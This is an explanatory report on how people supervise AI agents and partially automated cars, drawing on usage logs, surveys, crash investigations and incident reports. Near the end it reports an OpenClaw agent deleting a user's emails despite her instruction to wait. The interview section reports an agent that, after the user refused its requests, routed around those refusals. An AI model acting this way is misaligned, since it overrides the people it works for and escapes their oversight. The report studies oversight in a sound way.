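Anthropic has also compared how much harm occurred under manual approval and automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

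Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is less informative than a randomised trial because users chose how to supervise each session. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches from automated review to checking each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible. Automated review could also bias the comparison in the other direction, because it allows longer runs, which give an agent more chances to do damage.

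Looking only at flagged sessions also leaves out how often each mode is flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of 100,000 sessions under automated review. If 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones contained serious harm, each mode would have 63 harmful sessions. The two modes would then be equally safe, apart from any harm that the systems failed to flag. Anthropic did not publish how often its systems flag each kind of session, or how many sessions it graded.

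The 6.3% figure also does not measure how often people approve harmful prompts. Many users have broad standing rules, so some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may have run without a prompt. The result is still evidence that automated review did not greatly increase serious harm, but it is weak evidence that it prevented any.

Anthropic could run a better comparison with data it probably already has. Automated review became the default on August 14, so many people started using it without choosing to. Comparing all of their sessions from just before and just after that date, flagged or not, would remove much of the bias that comes from users choosing whether to use it.

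In October, Anthropic extended this default to most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It was to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached their accounts. The company says it used its earlier test results to strengthen automated review across all its products, but its published data come only from Claude Code. Good results from coding may not carry over to tasks such as answering email, where mistakes are harder to undo.

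### Coding sessions outside Anthropic

Johnston and colleagues found in OpenAI's Codex records that the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, and that growth was fastest among people who were not developers. In December 2025, 2.1% of active individual users made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%.

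Most users still run one agent at a time. In a week in June, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of users on business plans never had two Codex tasks running at once. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of workers never ran more than one at once, and 28.6% had at least five running at once at some point.

These records contain little about how people supervise agents, but they do show that some people could not have closely watched all of their agents' work. The OpenAI employees in the top 1% recently had agents running for about 71 hours in an average day. Even without sleeping, a person could give only 24 of those hours undivided attention, so at least two thirds of the work ran without it. The median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on the day the researchers measured, which one person could have watched.

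Researchers outside AI companies can study sessions that programmers publish. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Some come from chat histories that people saved alongside their code on GitHub, and the rest come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection from developers who agreed to have their sessions logged. People who publish their sessions may behave differently from those who don't, but no AI company selected the data.

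In the SWE-chat sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. Most objections therefore came after the agent had stopped, and approval and interruption rates don't measure them. This supports the idea that supervision has changed form, at least for code that a programmer can still correct.

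### What people hand to browser agents

The largest study of browser agents comes from Perplexity. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of millions of queries to the company's Comet browser between July 9 and October 22, 2025. They counted a query as agentic if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program.

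Programmers were less dominant here than in the coding records. People in digital technology made up 28% of the agent's users, and students 12%. Personal tasks accounted for 55% of agentic queries, professional tasks for 30% and educational ones for 16%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Use was much higher in richer countries.

Early Comet users may seem more enthusiastic than later ones largely because they had access for longer. People who got Comet in July made nine times as many agentic queries per person as those who got it in October, but they also had about five times as long to make them. If everyone had started as soon as they could, the July group would have made less than twice as many queries per person per day.

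A classifier sorted the queries into tasks, and the results suggest that people mostly used the agent to find things.

| Area | Searching, share of agentic queries | Acting, share of agentic queries |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and other transport | 2.55% | 0.26% (booking) |
| Lodging | 1.70% | 0.10% (booking) |
| Email | 2.81% | 0.55% (sending) |
| Stocks | 0.65% | 0.18% (buying or selling) |
| Jobs | 2.01% | 2.31% (completing applications) |

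Only about one in ten queries about transport involved a booking, so most travellers apparently let the agent search and then booked for themselves. This looks like sensible caution, though early versions of the agent may also have handled checkout pages poorly. Job applications are the exception, and a mistake in one could lose the applicant an interview. The smallest shares are uncertain because only 81% of the classifier's task labels matched the reference answers.

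The Comet study does not report approval rates. There may have been few approvals to count, because Staufer and colleagues found that Comet kept working on its own after the user started it.

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares Perplexity's newer agent, Computer, with the company's search assistant, using sessions that began with nearly identical queries. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, and the search assistant for 33 seconds. In a newsletter article of the same title, lead author Jeremy Yang reports that Computer showed approval prompts in 24.2% of sessions and asked open clarifying questions in 16.9%. Users stopped Computer at least once in 3.7% of sessions and the search assistant in 3.4%.

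Users stopped Computer and the search assistant at similar rates, but Computer ran about 47 times as long, so they stopped it far less often per minute of work. Yang takes the similar stop rates as a sign that people largely trust Computer to finish, though they might also have walked away. A person who starts a 26-minute task and goes to lunch produces the same record as one who watches throughout and finds nothing wrong.

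PPC Land's *Perplexity co authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity and that the data are the company's own. Anthropic and OpenAI also studied their own products. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that existing research concentrates on American platforms and that little is known about use on Chinese ones.

### What happens before and after the click

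A log records that a user clicked "approve", but not whether they read the request. The time before the click would help a little. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically took 16 seconds to decide on even a short description, so an approval after half a second is unlikely to be a considered decision. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that the user considered the request, because they may have been doing something else.

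The log doesn't show whether the user was right to approve a request, even if they read it. Anthropic's grading model could estimate how much harm an action did and whether the user had asked for it only from what appeared in the session. A command to delete a folder looks the same in the log whether the folder held old test files or the only copy of someone's thesis.

The consequences of an agent's work often appear after the session, when Anthropic can't see them. The company does not know whether people used or discarded the code from the 400,000 sessions. For agents that other businesses build on its models, it can't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated. If someone reviews an agent's work later in another program, supervision looks weaker in the logs than it was.

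SWE-chat ran a security scanner on public code before and after each change. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when people left the coding entirely to the agent, compared with 0.15 when they shared it and 0.12 when they wrote it alone. Yet users pushed back about equally often whether they shared the coding or left it to the agent. Those who left it to the agent may have had less experience or different kinds of projects, and not every scanner warning is a real vulnerability. Still, a company that judged oversight only by counting objections would have rated the two groups about equally, although those who left the coding to the agent accepted about three times as many apparent vulnerabilities per line.

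## Road evidence on drivers who supervise automation

Unlike most usage logs, a car crash often shows that nobody caught a mistake in time, and many cars record the last seconds before it. Driver assistance also provides the longest record of ordinary people supervising a machine that navigates. Pilots have used autopilots for longer, but they train for it. Millions of people use driver assistance, and when it fails they may have only seconds to take over. There is good evidence that many drivers do other things while the car steers, but much weaker evidence on how many crashes this causes, because the public data omit how far people drive with the systems on.

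### A month behind the wheel

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two studies in which the institute and MIT's AgeLab followed drivers for about a month. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. With the system on, they were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something else with their eyes and hands than when they drove unassisted. Some grew more distracted as the weeks passed, and others were distracted from the start. One of the three groups of volunteers was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system.

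Drivers choose when to switch on Pilot Assist. If they mostly used it on long, easy stretches of road, where they might have picked up a phone anyway, part of the difference is due to the road rather than Pilot Assist.

In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3. According to Malay Mail (2024), they covered over 19,300 km with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 km. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Quartz reported that first reminders became 26% more common between the first and fourth weeks, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. The longer people used Autopilot, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert stopped.

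These drivers had learned how to end an alert, so tracking only the escalations would have made them seem to be growing more attentive. The sensor measured force on the wheel, which is a poor measure of attention, and about half of the alerts came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The sample of fourteen people is too small to trust the exact percentages.

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems on what they believed about the car, which neither study measured. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.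 None of these cars can drive itself, so this is fairly direct evidence of over-trust.

Super Cruise had the worst results here, although people in the earlier telephone survey on product names had expected less of it than of Autopilot. Driving hands-free every day may shape people's expectations of a system more than its name does. The three groups also bought different cars, and people who wanted a self-driving car may have picked the system that came closest.

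### What 956 Autopilot crashes had in common

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Autopilot for more than two years. It reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which the system was allegedly in use. It excluded 489 of them, for example because there was too little data, the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was off.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the other 111, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on.

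NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports estimates of how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators had enough data.

| How long the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

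Most drivers did not use this time. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. The drivers had also met Autopilot's criteria for paying attention.

These figures can't show how often supervision fails, because they cover only crashes and leave out drivers who saw a hazard and braked in time. Drivers who steer for themselves also hit things they could have seen, and NHTSA did not publish comparable figures for them. The analysis does establish that in most of these crashes the driver had enough time to take over.

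The 111 accidental switch-offs are a different failure, because these drivers did intervene. They turned the wheel, the car stopped steering, and they apparently didn't realise that they now had to steer. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined most closely, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Other makers' systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed on their own. A browser agent could cause similar confusion if a user took over to correct one field, and then the user and the agent each left the rest of the form to the other.

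NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among its competitors because Autopilot had weak checks on the driver and could be used almost anywhere. It concluded that this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency inferred these expectations from drivers' behaviour, since the crash records contain little about them. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

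### How investigators infer overreliance

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain roads. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the last half minute before the crash.

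| Time before impact | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | The car warns the driver that he is looking away from the road |
| About 12 seconds | The Honda comes into clear view on a straight, lit road |
| 8 seconds | The car warns the driver again |
| Last 5 seconds | He looks mostly at the central screen, and the car gives no warning |
| Last 0.2 seconds | He glances at the road |
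| Impact | The Ford is doing 74.7 mph, and neither the driver nor the car has braked or steered |

Each warning meant that he had looked away for at least five continuous seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds according to one passage of the report, and about one second according to another. He told police he had been following directions to a charging station. Another driver had swerved around the Honda shortly before, so an attentive driver could avoid it.

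The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted because he relied too much on the car. It cited his glances, the two warnings and evidence that he understood BlueCruise. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. The investigators did not interview him.

The NTSB counts a driver as overreliant if they use automation without properly monitoring it, so proof that the driver wasn't watching is nearly proof of overreliance. Such proof doesn't establish whether he trusted the car too much, though he may have expected it to brake. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because false alarms could cause sudden braking. The owner's manual doesn't specifically mention this limit, so a driver could know the manual well and still believe that the car would stop.

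Or he may have been absorbed in the map without thinking about the car, as drivers of ordinary cars sometimes are. Comparing his glances with BlueCruise on and off would help separate these explanations, but the camera module records only while the system is on. Still, few people would look away for five seconds twice in half a minute at 75 mph if they had to steer, so the NTSB's conclusion is probably right in the sense that the automation made his inattention possible.

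The same report covers a crash in Philadelphia eight days later, which is a much weaker example of overreliance on automation. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using her phone, and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB again cited overreliance, but the alcohol, phone use or speed alone might have been enough to cause the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed a 2018 Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, on the system's limitations and on the driver, who relied too much on the car and was probably playing a phone game. It also faulted Tesla for monitoring the driver ineffectively.

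### Whether watching the driver helps

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should be a better check than a sensor in the steering wheel, because the driver can't pass the check by nudging the wheel. But the camera software in the San Antonio Ford rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, in the last five seconds before the crash.

The Ford car warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the count. A driver could therefore spend nearly all of a minute looking at a screen without a warning. In a simulator study cited by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard, and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds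 and had no collisions. The NTSB wants Ford to add up short distractions over a longer period. It also found that Ford's camera system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at an object in front of it.

Tesla's recall tested a remedy on a much larger scale. The update added more prominent warnings and, as Teslarati reported, suspended drivers from automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention. By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

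It is less certain whether Tesla's Autopilot recall worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on the day it closed the original investigation. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that updated cars had been involved in at least 20 crashes by May 2024. NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera obscured and found no difference in how the warnings began before and after the update. The Associated Press (2024) reported that owners had to opt in to parts of the remedy and could reverse some of them. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

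Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update failed, since it might have prevented a hundred others. To find out, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, adjusting for where and when people drove.

Locking inattentive drivers out of a driving system doesn't seem to have corrected their beliefs about it. Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) reports that for about 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users in the IIHS survey, the system had at some point switched off and wouldn't restart. These two groups were also the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. This is weak evidence against lockouts, because ProPILOT Assist, which the survey also covered, had no lockout and the survey didn't follow anyone over time. A lockout may also protect the driver on the trip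 when it happens, even if it doesn't change their beliefs.

Designers can also leave some of the work to the driver. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* points out that when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on, while the Tesla and General Motors systems it studied stop centring the car. Leaving some work to the driver fits the older laboratory finding that people who keep some control lose less awareness, but it has not yet been shown to prevent crashes.

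### Full Self-Driving under investigation

In 2026 NHTSA turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which handles city streets as well as motorways. In March it upgraded an inquiry into crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million cars. This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

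NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras' visibility had degraded or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

These crashes may involve less over-trust than the Autopilot ones. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had disabled FSD's ability to respond, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A driver can see glare, but not whether it is impairing the cameras. A driver who has watched the car handle glare twenty times has some reason to expect it to do so again. Paying more attention would help such a driver only if they also knew what to look for.

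NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), in October 2025. It covers about 2.9 million cars and behaviour such as driving through red lights, which a supervising driver can see for themselves. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* put the number of reported violations at more than 50.

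Early reports about individual crashes are unreliable. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) said the car had reportedly been using driver assistance. By then NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. A month later, the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Outsiders often can't check such details. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) described further deaths in November and noted that the federal records were redacted.

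### Whether supervised cars crash less

A letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026) cites Tesla's claims that FSD is ten times safer than a human driver, or has 85% fewer crashes, and lists flaws in the comparison. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group. It also compared its own fairly new cars with a national fleet that is much older and has fewer safety features.

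The time limit for attributing a crash to the system matters most for supervision. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before hitting it, Tesla would not count the crash as involving FSD, even though FSD created the danger.

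Federal crash reports don't show whether Ford's BlueCruise is safer than Tesla's Autopilot. Ford reported 35 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025, but NHTSA doesn't require makers to report how many miles people drive with these systems, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports. Makers also learn about crashes in different ways. Tesla's cars send data mostly after crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Ford learned of a crash in San Antonio two weeks afterwards, when the driver posted on an owners' forum.

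In a July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, from FSD to manual driving. These data could fill part of this gap. KSAT (2026) reported that, at the hearing on the Ford crashes, the NTSB cited a lack of safety benefits from partial automation. So far, the case that supervised driving prevents crashes relies mainly on manufacturers' claims.

Even a fair comparison of crash rates would measure the car and driver together. If FSD crashed half as often as human drivers, it could be because drivers supervise it well, or because it seldom needs them and they hardly watch. In the second case, the low crash rate would not hold on any road where the system drove badly.

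### Cars without a supervising driver

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver supervising them, so their safety record doesn't depend on whether a person in the front seat was paying attention. Fortune reported in November 2026 on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. The analysis is the company's own, and much depends on how comparable the human drivers are, for example in the roads they use.

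An average crash rate can still miss serious mistakes. That same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a closed construction area and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so the incidents would not have worsened its crash figures. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. An alert driver would probably have stopped at the patrol cars. With no driver to correct the mistake, a regulator stepped in and restricted all the cars at once.

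Tesla now faces this kind of scrutiny too. It put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. If a car with supervised FSD did this, Tesla could say that the driver should have braked, but it could not say that of a Cybercab passenger, who has no brake pedal.

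Waymo's record is therefore weak evidence about whether a supervised system is safe. It suggests that a good enough system can do without a supervisor, but a company can't get the same result by building a weaker system and asking the customer to watch it.

### What carries over to software agents

The most directly applicable lesson is that people can learn to pass an attention check without paying attention. Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel, and an agent's users can learn to click "approve". If a company made users wait five seconds before they could approve a payment, many would probably learn to wait out the delay without checking the payment. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose would be harder to pass by habit, though no carmaker could safely use them on a public road.

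How long a driver has to react depends on the car's speed, whereas an agent that asks for permission usually waits as long as the user needs. A user with ten minutes to read a prompt cannot blame a lack of time the way the Autopilot drivers who had less than two seconds could. Between prompts, however, the user can have less time than a driver, because an agent can delete a folder faster than a driver can brake. The road evidence is therefore more relevant to someone watching an agent live than to someone answering its requests.

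Danger on a road is also easier to recognise than an agent's mistake. Most people who look at a stopped car for a second or two will understand the problem, so it makes sense to track a driver's eyes. A traveller could stare at the Oslo booking for a minute and miss the baggage fee. Gaze was also an unreliable indicator in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, so a webcam would probably be a poor way to check on an agent's supervisor.

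People can reverse many of an agent's mistakes, for example by restoring yesterday's code, but they can't undo a collision at 75 mph. However, a driver knows about a collision or near miss at once and may become more careful for a while, whereas an agent's silent errors give its user no reason to be more careful.

Many drivers look away while supervising automation, even though their own lives are at stake. There is little reason to expect more vigilance from someone whose agent is sorting email. Inattention can also harm other people, as when a coding agent damages a shared database. In the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, both Ford drivers had minor injuries, and three people in other cars died.

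## What users report, and what incident reports add

Researchers have to ask people what they expect of agents, because recordings of their behavior don't show it. In surveys and interviews published in 2026, most users describe themselves as cautious. They want to approve important actions, and few would hand over a whole task. But many admit to skimming requests or approving them by default. Incident reports add cases in which supervision failed, sometimes despite the user's precautions.

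### How programmers describe their supervision

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, noticed that the requests were all similar, and "stopped caring". Another said that if they had three hours to deliver something, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

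Such answers depend heavily on the question. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people said this but did not say they read requests carefully. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through contacts, Reddit and social media, and people with strong views on permissions were probably more likely to take part.

Dhanorkar interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described four forms of oversight. Salerno and colleagues asked about similar practices in their survey.

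| Form of oversight | What developers did | Closest survey answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | 50.5% set limits beforehand |
| Planning together | Drafted the plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces | No comparable figure |
| Watching live | Glanced at logs and stopped the agent if it went off course | 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent |
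| Review afterwards | Read the changes and ran tests | 52.3% check the finished result |

The developers Dhanorkar interviewed rarely watched agents live, because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly and left little to watch. This seems to conflict with the survey's 69.2%, but that figure could also include people who interrupt an agent only once a month.

These developers relied on four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. Some of this is sensible. One developer let agents "run wild" on demos, while another read every line of code that other teams would depend on.

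The last shortcut is harder to defend because people who use it rely on the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding it "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

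### What people would hand over

Outside programming, how much people want to delegate to AI depends on the task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios, one from each area of life, for 2,601 ratings in total. In 15.0% of ratings, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16.0% they wanted it to do none. They were keenest to delegate tasks in travel and communication, and least keen to delegate those in mental health and emotional support.

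Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control. The written answers only partly support this. When people described how the AI should do a task, two thirds asked for help or collaboration, but only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. The question didn't mention approval, so some people may have taken it for granted. Even so, few people seem to think of oversight unless someone brings it up.

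When researchers ask about approval, people can want it strongly. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can send messages, edit files and run commands. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
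|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email differed from the other tasks because OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the students first, and all 20 objected. The submission check had higher stakes, but the agent only named a file, which the student could still look at before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect. They call the students' reaction "delegation regret", which is regret that the agent acted without authorisation even though it did the job well.

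The email is an awkward example of this because the task was to draft *and send* it. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email but still expected a chance to read it first. That expectation is reasonable, but "without authorisation" is too strong a description. The email also received the lowest success rating, so its quality may explain some of the lost trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order, which could also have affected the ratings.

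Eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file they hadn't asked for, although the schedule it made was useful. Because nothing went wrong, a log that recorded only errors would have missed their surprise.

### Whether trust leads to over-reliance

Warnings about over-trust often assume that people who trust an agent stop checking it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) tested this assumption with 56 students, most of them in computer science and engineering. Each student watched seven short videos, answered a question about each, and then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI. They rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose what they would do with a similar video: reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate the task fully.

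Students fully delegated to the AI in only 48 of the 392 choices (12.2%). Chiatti and colleagues count ratings of 3 and 4 as high trust, and in 79.3% of those cases the students still kept control by checking or refusing the AI's help. The results are less reassuring when the choices are split by rating.

| Trust rating | Choices | Reject | Use but check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 175 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
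| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

In this experiment, nearly all the choices to delegate fully (45 of 48) came with high trust, but trust was not enough on its own. Even at the highest trust rating, students would have delegated fully in only 42% of cases. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher, enough to turn odds of 1 to 15 into roughly even odds.

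The students also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust did not rise correspondingly. The odds of delegating increased by an estimated 22% with each video, which would roughly triple them between the first and the seventh. The estimate is imprecise, and fatigue, practice or familiarity could explain the increase, but the finding suggests that people may check a system less without trusting it more.

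None of this measures over-reliance directly. The students were choosing for a future video, so the AI had no new error for them to accept. They also only had to say that they would check, whereas a programmer with a deadline has to find the time to do it. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed trusted the tool but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to", and described reading nothing when time was short.

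Most people who trust a system still plan to check it, so the claim that trust leads straight to over-reliance is wrong about their intentions. Over-reliance can begin when they don't carry out the plan, and a survey about intentions will miss that.

### Stated caution and recorded behaviour

The best evidence of a gap between what people plan and what they do is Yan's experiment, in which people often approved kinds of action they had earlier said an assistant should never carry out on its own. Not all of these approvals contradict what people said earlier, because approving a request isn't quite the same as letting the assistant act alone. Still, saying "never" about a kind of action was a poor predictor of what people did when a specific request arrived.

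Other comparisons are between different groups of people. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but in Anthropic's trial, testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. Both can be true if "more carefully" means only a brief look where they would otherwise not look at all. The survey respondents were also describing their own work, while the testers were in a test environment.

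High logged approval rates don't contradict the survey either, but other usage records make it hard to rely on users' own reports of caution. For example, 22.4% of respondents said they refuse blanket permission, while most Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. These figures are consistent with a cautious minority, but they provide little evidence of how many of the others check carefully.

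Users' answers are more useful for explaining behaviour than for measuring it. Someone who approves a request within a second may be tired, working in a sandbox where little can go wrong, or sure they have seen the same request before. Interviewees gave all these reasons, and each calls for a different response. A tired user might need fewer prompts, while the user in the sandbox may not need any help.

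The interviews also include a programmer who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued the task another way, and the programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Approval counts would miss this problem, because several successful refusals in a log look like good oversight. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A user could then forbid anything that requires their password, instead of only refusing to let the agent open one file.

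### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, the agent OpenClaw deleted a large number of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to wait. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident made her the most talked about person at Meta for a day. The student experiment also used OpenClaw.

According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), Yue first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust. TechBriefly (2026) put the trial at several weeks. When she connected her real inbox, she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". She was trusting that good results on a small inbox would carry over to a large one and that the agent would keep following a written instruction.

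The agent then began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post and described her screenshot, in which the agent runs one command after another. One command includes the note "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of emails to keep. TechBriefly reported that more than 200 emails were gone.

Yue attributes the incident to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary. She thinks the large inbox triggered this and that the summary left out her instruction. If the small inbox never filled the available space, the problem could not have appeared there.

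The agent's own account, however, suggests that it still had the instruction when it acted. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This is weak evidence because her question had just put the instruction back into the conversation, so the agent could have given the same answer even if it had lost the instruction earlier.

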